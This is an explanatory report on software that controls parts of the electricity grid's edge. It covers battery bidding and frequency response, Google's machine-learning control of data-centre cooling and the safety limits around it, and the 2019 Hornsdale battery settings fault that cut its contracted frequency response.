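# Software that already acts on the electricity grid's edge: batteries, virtual power plants, demand response and data-centre cooling

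## How electricity is balanced, and what it means to let software act

The grid edge is the part of the power system where customers, small generators, batteries and flexible loads connect, beyond the system operator's central control room. Software already makes many of the decisions there. It offers the output of large batteries in wholesale markets, charges and discharges fleets of home batteries, and adjusts thermostats and data-centre cooling, mostly without a person approving each action. Large batteries that trade for profit often connect to high-voltage lines rather than to a local network, but this report includes them because their owners' software controls them.

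In closed-loop control, software measures, decides and acts repeatedly without anyone approving each step. Its algorithmic authority consists of the actions it may take this way and the limits on them. A company or regulator can grant this authority explicitly, or it can build up gradually as more small devices come under common control. People let software act alone largely because the grid needs correcting quickly, so this section first explains how the grid is balanced.

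### Supply, demand and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply electricity at the moment customers use it. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. NESO's *What is frequency?*, a beginner's page from the British system operator, explains that mains current in Britain alternates in direction 50 times a second, written as 50 hertz (Hz). Australia also runs at 50 Hz, and North America runs at 60 Hz. In conventional power stations, this alternation comes from heavy spinning generators, and all the generators on one grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, treats each such grid as a single large machine.

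When a big power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power, and for the first few seconds the missing energy comes from the spinning mass of the remaining generators. The generators slow down and frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and frequency rises. NERC compares the grid to a water tank that customers drain and pumps refill. The water level represents frequency and must stay within a narrow range.

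Grid frequency is allowed to vary only slightly. NESO has to keep it within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and aims for within 0.2 Hz in normal conditions. In the National Electricity Market (NEM), which covers eastern and south-eastern Australia, the standard in force in 2019 required frequency to stay between 49.85 and 50.15 Hz for 99% of the time, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (Besanko, 2022). Many electric motors slow down and use less power when frequency falls, which corrects some of the imbalance automatically. But NERC warns that without any other correction, supply and demand might balance again only at a very low frequency, after cascading outages or a complete collapse.

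### From seconds to a day ahead

The fastest deliberate corrections are local. A governor, the speed control on a generator, senses the frequency at its own site and adjusts the generator's output to counter any deviation from normal. It acts within milliseconds to seconds, well before a control-room instruction could take effect. Governors stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to normal. A setting called droop determines how strongly each generator responds.

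Batteries and solar panels have no spinning mass. They connect to the grid through power electronics called inverters and use sensing and control to imitate a governor, with what NERC calls "varying degrees of success". A battery's entire response therefore depends on software and its settings, including the part that a turbine gets from its spinning mass.

Central control takes over within minutes. The operator's computers collect measurements from across the grid, typically every two to six seconds, calculate the gap between supply and demand, and signal selected units to raise or lower their output. This process, called automatic generation control, returns frequency to normal. Nobody in the control room approves the individual signals. Grid operators were thus routinely using fully closed-loop control well before anyone connected a large battery.

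Automatic systems can also take drastic action. AEMO's *Frequency Control*, an undated fact sheet from the operator of the NEM, describes under-frequency load shedding, in which relays cut off blocks of customers as frequency falls past a series of thresholds. People choose the thresholds, blocks and time delays beforehand, and there is no time to consult them again when frequency falls.

Dispatch, the operator's instruction on how much each resource should produce or consume, is slower than all of this. In the NEM, the operator issues new instructions every five minutes. Software called the dispatch engine takes the offers of generators and batteries and looks for what AEMO describes as the "least-cost" combination that meets demand. In a simplified example, demand is 100 MW. A wind farm offers 60 MW at $0 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a battery offers 30 MW at $70, and a gas plant offers 50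 MW at $120. The engine takes all of the wind, all of the battery and 10 MW of gas. All three receive $120 per MWh, because the gas plant's offer is the most expensive one needed. If the battery had offered 40 MW at $70, the gas plant would have stayed off and the battery would have "set the price" at $70 for both itself and the wind farm. The real engine must also keep flows within the limits of the transmission lines and buy frequency services at the same time.

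Owners decide what to offer, either through a trader or with software, and the operator's software selects which offers to accept. In the NEM, an owner sets price bands the day before and can then move quantities between them by rebidding. Most of the new authority at the grid edge is on the owners' side.

Batteries' influence on prices in the NEM has grown quickly. In the first quarter of 2026 they overtook hydro as the most frequent price-setter, at 32% of intervals (AEMO, *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026*, 2026). Their share rose to 36% in the second quarter, up from 17% a year earlier (AEMO, *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026*, 2026). These figures count both charging and discharging, because a battery's offer to buy can set the price as well as its offer to sell. They do not measure how many of the offers came from software acting alone.

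### What a battery sells

One of a large battery's two main products is energy, which its operator buys when prices are low and sells when they are high. Traders call this arbitrage. On a grid with a lot of solar power, it mostly means charging around midday and discharging after sunset.

The other is readiness to correct frequency. Australians call these frequency control services FCAS, and there are two kinds. Units providing regulation services continually adjust in small steps, following the central signals described above. For contingency services, Besanko explains, AEMO pays a provider to stand by, and the provider's equipment monitors the local frequency and reacts automatically if a power station or line suddenly fails. In 2019 the NEM had six markets for contingency services, one to raise and one to lower frequency at each of three speeds: six seconds, 60 seconds and five minutes.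 Batteries suit this work because they can change output almost at once. Britain's Dynamic Containment service, which NESO launched in 2020, responds within half a second.

Australia's first big batteries earned much of their money from services such as frequency control, but by 2024 arbitrage had become the main source, RenewEconomy reported that year. In the second quarter of 2026, the NEM's batteries bought energy for AU$53.4 million and sold it for AU$106.2 million, a net AU$52.8 million, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year*. They earned only AU$4.8 million from frequency services. The average gap between buying and selling prices had shrunk from AU$342 to AU$51 per MWh in twelve months.

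The shift matters for the software because arbitrage depends heavily on forecasts. A gas plant with a steady fuel supply can offer power at roughly the cost of the gas. A battery holds at most a few hours of output, so each megawatt-hour it sells now is one it cannot sell later. The cost of selling at six o'clock is therefore the price the battery could have got at eight, which the software can only forecast.

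Suppose a battery that can deliver 100 MW for two hours is full at 6 pm, and the forecast prices for the next three hours are $150, $140 and $100 per MWh. The sensible plan is to sell in the first two hours, for $29,000. Then the wind drops and the price in the third hour rises to $600, when the battery is already empty. With perfect foresight it would have sold in the first and third hours for $75,000, so it earned 39% of the possible revenue. Commitments to frequency services complicate the plan further, because a battery committed to raising output in an emergency must keep some charge and spare power capacity in reserve.

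Actual results are close to this invented example. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia’s NEM BESS fleet earns AU$29 million in August* reports that in August 2026 the fleet earned 54% of what a trader with perfect foresight would have made, up from 48% in July. Forecasting error may not explain the whole shortfall, since owners may also hold batteries back to reduce wear. Batteries can also run low at a bad time. In June 2026, one fell from 21.4% to 3.2% of its capacity during an event lasting two hours and 35 minutes, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia’s grid-scale battery storage fleet generates AU$17.98 million in the NEM*. As batteries set the price more often, forecasting the evening price also means forecasting what other batteries' software will offer.

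### Rules, optimisation and learning

The word "AI" covers very different machinery in this field, and three kinds of controller are worth keeping apart.

A controller with fixed rules follows instructions that someone wrote, such as disconnecting a block of load if frequency falls below a set value. Anyone who knows the rule and the measurement can predict the action. Load shedding and ordinary thermostats work this way.

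An optimiser starts from a goal and a hand-written model of the equipment, and searches for the best plan. For a battery doing nothing but arbitrage, the core of the problem fits on two lines:

maximise Σ pₜ (dₜ − cₜ)

subject to sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + ηcₜ − dₜ and 0 ≤ sₜ ≤ S

Here pₜ is the forecast price in interval t, cₜ the energy the battery buys, dₜ the energy it sells, sₜ the energy stored, S the most it can hold, and η the share of purchased energy left after charging and discharging. A practical version adds limits on power, a cost for battery wear and the revenue from frequency services. The software solves for the whole day, carries out the first step, and solves again when new prices and forecasts arrive. Every part of the problem can be inspected except the origin of pₜ, which often comes from a model fitted to past data.

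A learned controller uses a model fitted to data to predict how its own actions will affect the equipment, or to choose those actions directly, not just to forecast outside conditions such as prices or weather. This helps when the equipment is too complicated to describe well with equations. The drawback is that nobody can tell how the controller will behave by reading the model, especially in conditions missing from the data.

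Much of what companies sell as AI for batteries appears to be optimisation fed by learned forecasts. *Autobidder*, Tesla's page for its battery-trading product, describes a system of this kind, in which forecasts of prices, load and generation feed the bids and dispatch decisions, and a team of "Machine Learning and Optimization Engineers" looks after the system. The page is marketing copy and doesn't specify how much of the final decision comes from a fitted model. That matters because an optimiser with a bad forecast will usually make a poor trade within written limits, whereas a learned controller may also wrongly predict the effects of its own actions.

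### Advice, approval and supervised action

A sophisticated controller does not necessarily have more authority to act than a simple one. Load shedding uses about the simplest logic on the grid and acts without any human involvement, while an elaborate learned model may only recommend actions. Software can give advice that a person carries out or ignores, prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it, or act in a closed loop while people watch the results and step in when something looks wrong.

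Approving every decision becomes hard to sustain in a five-minute market, which has 288 intervals a day. A trader who had to approve every change for several batteries would soon be approving by habit. Supervisors look at results over time instead of individual bids. Tesla, for example, lists its engineers' tasks as overseeing performance and project goals and tracking market conditions. One installation can also combine these arrangements, with a battery responding to grid frequency by itself while a person still approves its bids. It therefore makes more sense to ask what authority the software has over each action than to call a whole system autonomous.

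### Five questions for every case

Five questions bring out how much authority a piece of software has and what stands behind it.

1. Who granted the authority? It may come from a regulator's rule, a contract with the owner, a customer's tick in a box or a default setting that nobody thought much about. With a virtual power plant, in which software coordinates many small devices as if they were one larger plant, thousands of households may each have agreed to something minor without anyone having decided on the sum.

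2. What may the software change? A bid, a temperature setting and a charging schedule are all narrow levers, though a narrow lever can still move a good deal of power. It also matters whether the software can alter its own limits or only work within them.

3. Which limits sit outside it? A software update can remove a limit that exists only in the software. A relay, a market price cap or a physical switch on the wall stays where it is even if the controller is completely wrong.

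4. Who can see what it is doing, and who can override it? The owner, the software company, the customer and the grid operator may each see a different part. Standby services are an awkward case. As Besanko notes, the long waits between emergencies make it difficult to detect a provider that is not complying.

5. What does an error cost, and who pays? A bad trade costs the battery's owner money, and a badly timed thermostat makes a house uncomfortable for an afternoon. The same mistake in many devices at once can disturb the frequency of the whole grid, and then the cost falls on people who never agreed to any of it.

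## Learned control of data-centre cooling at Google

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove continuously. In 2018 Google announced that machine-learning software was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, without an operator approving each change. Google owned both the servers and the software, so it could authorise this itself and would bear most of the consequences of a mistake.

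In a typical large data centre, chillers and cooling towers produce cold water. Air-handling units on the server floor use the water to cool air, which fans push past the racks. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that cooling takes 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy. Controlling it mostly means choosing setpoints, which are targets, such as a water temperature, that simpler local controllers maintain. This is hard to do well because the machines affect each other. If the cooling towers work harder, they use more power but deliver colder water, so the chillers need less power. The best balance changes with the weather and the server load, and engineers cannot write a rule for every combination.

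### From advice to direct control

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that only gave advice. Google described it in a 2016 blog post, *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. The developers trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. A building with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the building outside its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

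The operators prompted the move to direct control, according to Gamble and Gao (2018) in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. They had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The developers then let the software act directly, under the operators' supervision. By then the operators had been able to judge its advice for about two years. This is the developers' account, and Gamble and Gao do not mention whether any operators objected.

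### The five-minute loop

Every five minutes, software in Google's cloud receives a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software discards actions that would break a safety constraint or whose predicted effects are highly uncertain, then chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends that action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against separate constraints and carries it out.

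Gamble and Gao give no equations, but *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains in detail how such a loop can work. It covers software from DeepMind and Google for the chiller plants of other buildings, with a core algorithm described as "similar" to the one in Google's data centres. In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions bring the highest reward, which here means low energy use. The software chooses 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of pumps to run. In each cycle it generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings within fixed limits. Ten neural networks, each trained from a different random starting point, then predict the energy use and the critical sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.

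The software treats disagreement among the ten networks as uncertainty. Let μ be the average of their predictions and σ the standard deviation, which measures how far they spread. For a sensor reading that must not exceed u, the software keeps an action only if

μ(reading) + σ(reading) ≤ u

and from the actions that pass every such test it normally picks the one with the lowest

μ(energy) + σ(energy)

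Suppose the supply water must not be warmer than 45°F. An action with an average predicted temperature of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5°F passes, because the two add up to 44.7°F. If another action has an average of 44.5°F and a spread of 0.8°F, the total is 45.3°F and the software discards it, even if it would save more energy.

In about one cycle in twenty, the software instead makes a weighted random choice among the remaining actions, favouring those that look promising but uncertain. It needs these experiments because conventional rules repeat the same few settings and leave little data about the alternatives. Luo and colleagues found that when networks were trained on data from those rules, their predictions often depended only on the building's current state and not on the proposed action. The team eventually trained the networks only on data from periods when the software was in control,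 although the rules had produced about ten times as much.

Google's system is a learned controller, but whether it counts as reinforcement learning is disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it unless a public primary source confirms that it is more than predictive control.

### What happens when a prediction is wrong

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The uncertainty estimate comes first in the loop, but it relies on the same networks whose errors it is meant to catch. Networks trained on the same records can make the same errors, so their predictions may agree closely and still be wrong.

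Two-layer verification depends less on the networks. The cloud software checks each action against a list of constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system checks it again against its own constraints. The second check can stop a forbidden setting even if the cloud software is completely wrong. It may still let through a setting that is normally acceptable but unsuitable in the circumstances. Google therefore monitors the results continuously, and if the software violates a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a jolt to the equipment. The conventional rules remain available as a backup, and the cloud software and the building communicate constantly.

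Operators can also leave AI control whenever they like, and their commands take priority over the software's. Luo and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which buildings ran on conventional rules by default and the software gained control only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the software broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or could not find an acceptable action. The developers and Trane Technologies, which provided the building management system, could each turn the software off by hand, but only Trane could then turn it back on.

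Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it could have, accepting smaller savings for greater safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

All of this depends on people writing down the right limits, which proved difficult in the commercial buildings. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on sensor readings. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never needed to list every one in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the software with no permitted action. Others ruled out things the conventional controller was already doing, so the team had to relax them.

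A learned controller can also come to depend on a sensor fault. In one building, a chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F too high compared with the sensor on the main supply pipe. The software learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F water, the warmest allowed. This saved energy and broke no limit. But if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have made the water too warm until the software adapted or another safeguard intervened. Luo and colleagues observed that recalibration causes sudden jumps in sensor readings.

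### Forty per cent and thirty per cent

Google's best-known result is the 40% reduction in cooling energy from the 2016 tests. Its post calls the reduction "up to" 40% in one place and "consistent" in another. The company also reported a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers. This saves a much smaller share of total electricity use. If the computers in a building used 100 units of energy and everything else used 12, a 15% cut in overhead would save 1.8 units, or about 1.6% of the total.

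Gamble and Gao reported that, under direct control, the power needed for each ton of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and around 30% below it nine months later. A ton of cooling equals about 3.5 kW of heat removed.

The 40% and 30% savings are not directly comparable, so the difference cannot be attributed to taking operators out of the loop. The 2016 result came from a test at one live data centre, illustrated with a typical day on which staff turned the recommendations on and off. The 2018 result comes from comparing months of operation with a period before AI control, using a different measure and software that worked within deliberately narrow limits.

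Some of the rise from 12% to 30% may have come from the weather, though Gamble and Gao attribute it to the growing amount of data. Luo and colleagues saw savings grow during one of their trials and suggested three possible reasons: better-trained networks, software fixes made during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The nine months at Google also spanned several seasons, and the software impressed one operator by using winter conditions to make colder water.

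Both figures come from Google itself. Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, warns in its briefing *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that reported savings from such systems are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators could achieve.

### Trials with more detail

Other published trials describe their methods in more detail. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a separate Google team's test of a simpler approach on one server floor. The team varied the fans and water valves at random within safe limits for three hours and fitted a linear model to the results. Their software then worked like the optimiser described earlier, making a new plan every 30 seconds, except that its model of the equipment came from data.

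Meta trained its controller in a physics-based simulator. Meta (2022) explained that experimenting on a live data centre is risky because a single miscalculation could cause a loss of power. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the controller began directly setting airflow to the servers in 2021, in a pilot at one data-centre region. Zhan and colleagues considered simulators too inaccurate, so they trained their software entirely on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in China, a method called offline reinforcement learning.

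| Trial | What the software controlled | Duration and comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and water valves on one Google server floor | About a day, against a week of conventional local control | 6% lower cost with the same type of temperature target; potentially about 9% with a better one |
| Luo and colleagues | Chiller plants at a university and a mixed-use commercial building | Three months at each site, alternating daily with conventional rules | 9% and 13% less energy |
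| Meta | Airflow in one pilot data-centre region | Pilot from 2021, reported in 2024, against the usual setting | 20% less fan energy and 4% less water |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and water valves in two server rooms | Over 2,000 hours during 2024, against conventional local control | 14–21% less air-unit energy relative to server energy |

The percentages cover different equipment. Meta's 20% covers only the supply fans. Zhan and colleagues counted the energy used by the air-handling units but not by the chillers that supply their cold water. Their software tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which can make the chillers work harder. The largest reduction in the more power-hungry room was from about 6% of the servers' energy use to just under 5%, and the saving for the whole building was somewhat smaller if the chillers used more energy as a result.

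The comparison periods also vary in quality. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the software and the rules, ignored the first two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. They had also tuned the rules beforehand, which made the baseline stronger. Their savings of 9% and 13% are therefore more convincing than larger figures from weaker comparisons. The savings shrank when the weather was warm and cooling demand was high, probably because there are fewer ways to run equipment that is near full capacity. The average saving may therefore overstate how much the software reduces electricity demand on a hot afternoon.

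Zhan and colleagues had less control over their experiment. At first the data-centre operator let them run only four of the air-handling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. In their headline comparison, they set the later runs, from September to November, against two days of conventional control in May. In a better test, they ran the software for 14 days in summer and conventional control for the next 14, and cooling used less energy under the software across the range of server loads. Global Data Solutions helped to fund the study, and its employees helped to write it.

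Lazic and colleagues compared similar operating conditions, but their test lasted only about a day. Conventional control was cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers lightly loaded. They wrote that a precise estimate of the savings would require longer experiments.

The safety record is encouraging within these limits. Zhan and colleagues reported no breach of the temperature limit in more than 2,000 hours. But on a small test rig with 22 servers, two other learning methods kept energy use low while letting the air get too warm, so the good record of one design does not show that learned control is safe in general. In the commercial buildings, the software and the conventional rules both occasionally broke some sensor limits, at similar rates.

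Teams that helped build the controllers reported all the savings in the table. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. Meta had moved beyond trials by 2024, when it was extending its system to more of its existing data centres. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a more cautious approach. A controller would move from simulation to a physical test rig, and then to a live data centre where it would only record what it would have done. Only after that would it control part of the equipment, starting with non-critical parts under supervision.

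### Which conditions carry over to a shared grid

The cooling cases show that learned software can work for months inside firm limits. But they had several advantages that a shared grid offers only in part, so they are not enough to establish that such software could safely take on more of the grid.

A company that saves money on cooling its data centre also pays if the servers overheat, so it has strong reason to set sensible limits and can decide how much risk a further saving is worth. A battery owner or an aggregator (a company that coordinates customers' devices and sells their combined response) keeps the profit from a more aggressive strategy, but other grid users share the cost if it causes a disturbance. Rules and penalties can make the owner or aggregator bear some of that cost, provided that someone can detect the fault. Data centres can also impose costs on the grid, especially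 if many disconnect at once, but the effects of a poor cooling decision usually stay inside one building.

Heat builds up in a data centre slowly enough for a five-minute control loop to detect and correct a mistake. Grid frequency can move dangerously within seconds, so a battery's automatic response has to be set correctly before an emergency begins. Some other tasks at the grid's edge also allow time for correction. A house warms up slowly when its air conditioning stops, and in the NEM a battery owner can change a bad bid within minutes but cannot recover energy already sold.

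A data centre can keep its conventional controller installed as a fallback and hand the equipment back to it, and a single battery or thermostat can have a similar fallback. With a large fleet, returning to default settings may cause trouble if thousands of devices switch at once. Google's system hands over control gradually, but separate companies controlling different fleets would have to coordinate to do the same.

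Testing is also easier in a building. The Chinese operator could let software run four cooling units, check the temperatures, and then allow more. An aggregator can also start small, with a few hundred homes, to find out whether the devices respond and the customers are comfortable. But a few hundred batteries are too small to noticeably move the grid's frequency or the market price, so a successful trial cannot show how a hundred thousand would affect either.

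## The Hornsdale battery and its 2019 settings fault

The Hornsdale Power Reserve is a large battery near Jamestown in South Australia. In July 2019 a software update cut its response to sudden changes in grid frequency by more than half, and its owner unknowingly kept selling the full response for almost four months. Unlike Google's cooling, Hornsdale involves several parties: one company owns the battery, another maintains its software, a state government pays for some of the capacity, and the grid operator relies on the result.

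### Who controls the battery

South Australia's government wanted a battery after a statewide blackout in September 2016. Neoen, a French energy company, won the contract, and Tesla supplied the equipment. When the battery started up in late 2017, it was the largest lithium-ion battery in the world. It could deliver 100 MW, charge at 80 MW and store 129 MWh, enough for about 75 minutes at full output, according to AEMO's *Initial operation of the Hornsdale Power Reserve Battery Energy Storage System* (2018). In 2020 Neoen enlarged it to 150 MW and 194 MWh, according to Open Electricity's *Hornsdale Power Reserve*.

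The state agreed to pay up to AU$41.8 million over ten years, according to the South Australian Auditor-General's *Battery storage procurement* (2018). In return it received exclusive rights to 70 MW of output and 10 MWh of stored energy, mainly to protect the grid in emergencies. That left Neoen 30 MW and 119 MWh to trade, enough to sell 30 MW for about four hours.

Several systems control the battery. A bidding algorithm works out what to offer from Neoen's 30 MW, according to Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 1 Technical and Market Impact Case Study*. When the battery provides regulation services, AEMO's central computers can send it a new output target every four seconds. ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, can send an emergency signal that makes the battery discharge at up to 100 MW in less than 150 milliseconds, which helps stop the main power link with Victoria from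 tripping.

The battery's local controls also measure frequency and respond on their own in about 100 milliseconds. AEMO explained that they do this at all times and across the battery's full range, whether or not anyone has bought the service. The 2019 fault was in these local controls.

### What people set in Autobidder

Tesla's bidding software, Autobidder, runs on the company's cloud servers. Tesla (2026) told the Australian government in a submission that a battery's operators set price thresholds, limits on the state of charge (the energy stored as a share of capacity) and priorities among competing objectives. The software then adjusts the offers for energy and frequency services as forecasts and conditions change. It also keeps the battery's use within the manufacturer's warranty limits and reserves any power and energy promised under other contracts, such as Hornsdale's contract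 with the state.

The market rules also limit a battery's offers to ten selling prices and ten buying prices.

Tesla argues that batteries need this automation to obey the rules. A frequency disturbance can drain or fill a battery unexpectedly, and the battery may then no longer have the energy promised in an earlier offer. Software can correct the offer quickly. In 2019 Hornsdale also offered more than it could deliver, but its state of charge was not the reason, so correcting its offers for state of charge more often would not have helped.

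Tesla opposed limits on automated bidding in its submission, so it had an interest in stressing human control. It wrote that such software does not have "unchecked autonomy" and cannot coordinate with competitors unless people make it do so. It also proposed independent verification of bidding algorithms, under the motto "trust but verify". The submission describes what an operator can set but does not disclose the values Neoen chose for Hornsdale.

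Tesla also sells Autobidder with a guaranteed minimum annual revenue. Under those contracts, Tesla can bear part of the cost of poor bidding, because it pays if the battery earns less than the minimum.

### Early effects on prices

Hornsdale's first large effect was to lower the price of frequency services. When South Australia risked being cut off from the rest of the grid, AEMO used to require 35 MW of regulation services from within the state, which few plants could supply. Aurecon estimated that this requirement added nearly AU$40 million to costs in each of 2016 and 2017. On one such day in September 2017, the price passed AU$9,000 per MWh. On a similar day in January 2018, with Hornsdale competing, it averaged AU$248, and AEMO estimated the saving at AU$3.5 million over five hours.

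Across the whole market, frequency services cost 57% less in the first quarter of 2018 than in the quarter before, a fall of AU$32.7 million. AEMO named Hornsdale and new demand response (customers changing their electricity use on request) as a key reason for the fall.

The largest estimate comes from Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 2 Technical and Market Impact Case Study*, which credits the battery with saving AU$116 million in 2019. Neoen's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Expansion HPRX Operations Report H12023* (2023) calls Aurecon an independent consultant. For each five-minute interval, Aurecon removed Hornsdale's accepted offers, filled the gap with the next cheapest offers from other plants, and recalculated the price. Aurecon acknowledged that the other plants would probably have bid differently without Hornsdale, which would have reduced the saving.

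About AU$80 million of the estimate comes from contingency services, the standby response to sudden failures. The calculation uses the amounts AEMO accepted from Hornsdale, but for almost four months of 2019 the battery could deliver less than half of those amounts. Its offers still lowered prices during those months, but buyers did not get all the standby capacity they paid for.

### An afternoon at the price cap

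RenewEconomy's *Tesla big battery setting market prices, including at $14,200 cap* reported that Hornsdale moved all its capacity into the highest price band shortly before 2 pm on a Thursday in January 2018, apparently the 18th. The market price cap, the highest price the rules allow, was then AU$14,200 per MWh. According to the article, AEMO's data listed the battery among the plants that set the price at the cap. Paul McArdle, the market analyst who noticed the bids, suggested that the battery had begun to bid like gas generators.

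In an update, RenewEconomy gave a simpler explanation for the offers from the 70 MW reserved for the state. The contract required Neoen to offer this capacity at the price cap. AEMO confirmed the arrangement and said it kept the reserve from running ahead of other generators in the state. An offer at the cap can still set the price when the market has used everything cheaper, so the requirement could make the battery look like an aggressive bidder.

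The contract does not explain why Neoen's own 30 MW moved to the top band. The purpose may have been to save charge for the late afternoon instead of selling it at 2 pm. Forecasts four hours ahead already showed late-afternoon prices above AU$10,000.

The Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity spot prices above $5000/MWh* (2018) lists the plants that set South Australia's price from 4.05 pm that day. Whenever the price reached AU$14,200 in that period, the plants listed belonged to AGL, Engie and Origin. Hornsdale may have set a brief earlier peak, but it did not set the later prices that stayed at the cap. The regulator also concluded that companies had not caused the high prices by moving capacity from low to high price bands.

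By late afternoon Neoen's 30 MW was on offer in the lowest price band, minus AU$1,000, so it was almost certain to sell. At 5.31 pm a rebid withdrew it because the battery's actual charge differed from the forecast. South Australia's price was still above AU$11,000 when the withdrawal took effect.

### What the droop setting does

Droop is the percentage change in frequency that would produce a unit's full output, so a smaller droop means a stronger response. On a battery it is a software setting, which Aurecon describes as "highly configurable". AEMO and Neoen agreed on a droop of 1.7% when they registered Hornsdale.

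On a 50 Hz grid, 1.7% is 0.85 Hz. Hornsdale does not respond until frequency leaves the normal band, which ends at 49.85 Hz on the low side. Its response at a lower frequency f is therefore

response = 100 MW × (49.85 − f) ÷ (50 × droop)

up to a maximum of 100 MW. At 49.5 Hz, frequency is 0.35 Hz below the band. With a droop of 1.7%, the battery delivers 0.35/0.85 of its capacity, or 41 MW. With a droop of 3.7%, it needs a fall of 1.85 Hz to reach full output, so it delivers only 0.35/1.85, or 19 MW.

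| Grid frequency | Response at 1.7% droop | Response at 3.7% droop |
|---|---|---|
| 49.70 Hz | 18 MW | 8 MW |
| 49.50 Hz | 41 MW | 19 MW |
| 49.09 Hz | 89 MW | 41 MW |
| 49.00 Hz | 100 MW | 46 MW |
| 48.00 Hz | 100 MW | 100 MW |

Until the battery reaches full output at the agreed setting, the weaker setting gives 1.7/3.7, or about 46%, of the agreed setting's response. The row for 49 Hz matters most to customers because automatic load shedding starts there. Just before anyone loses power, the battery delivers its full output at the agreed setting but less than half of it at the weaker one.

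The battery had responded in line with the agreed setting in an emergency on 25 August 2018, when the line between Queensland and New South Wales tripped and frequency to the south fell to 49.12 Hz. The formula gives a response of 86 MW, and Aurecon measured 84.3 MW. Relays cut off customers in New South Wales and Victoria that day but none in South Australia.

### From the update to the correction

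At 10.05 am on 23 July 2019, Tesla updated the battery's firmware, the software built into its equipment. Tesla was working under contract to Neoen's subsidiary, Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd, which owned the battery and sold its services. The update changed the droop from 1.7% to 3.7%. Justice Besanko's Federal Court judgment, which relies on facts agreed by the company and the regulator, does not explain the change.

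The company kept offering the amounts AEMO had registered under the old setting. These amounts differ between services because AEMO's formula accounts for the speed of the response as well as the droop. Hornsdale could offer 63 MW of six-second response, 19 MW of 60-second response and 41 MW of five-minute response, in each direction. After the update it could deliver 29, 9 and 19 MW.

On 9 October the Kogan Creek coal power station in Queensland stopped unexpectedly and frequency fell. AEMO was counting on Hornsdale's six-second service, but the battery could provide at most 46% of what it had sold. According to the agreed facts, this partial response helped bring frequency back to normal, although Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* (2022) reported that the battery did not provide the services at all. South Australia's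 fleet of home batteries, covered in a later section, also responded.

AEMO analysed the event and told the company about the shortfall on 12 November, almost five weeks afterwards. The company had not known about it until then. Tesla began investigating the next day and restored the 1.7% setting at 5.10 pm on 14 November. It took until 20 November to confirm that the July update was the cause.

### Why the fault stayed hidden

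The bids matched the battery's registration, so AEMO's dispatch engine accepted them. Nobody compared the registered droop with the value in the firmware.

The case is weak evidence about the dangers of learned bidding. The local controls follow a very simple fixed rule, and they applied it correctly with the wrong number in it. The judgment does not specify whether a person or a program submitted the offers, but this would have made little difference, because a trader with the same information would have offered the same amounts.

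The case does show a weakness in how the parties divided authority over the battery. AEMO had agreed the droop with the owner and planned around it, but the value was stored in firmware that a maintenance contractor could change despite the agreement. The owner did not test the battery's response after the update. Its compliance programme called for checks after major disturbances, and the owner had not identified accidental settings changes as a risk.

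In April 2018 AEMO noted that Hornsdale had not yet had to demonstrate a full response, since large frequency deviations are rare. Small deviations are much more common, and Aurecon found that the battery regularly responded to them with a few megawatts. After the update, each of those responses would also have been 54% too small. Anyone comparing detailed frequency records with the battery's output could probably have seen the evidence within days or weeks.

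Even the large disturbance at Kogan Creek did not alert the owner to the problem. Besanko recorded that the company did too little monitoring with high-speed frequency data, and that its systems had still not detected the problem when AEMO contacted the company.

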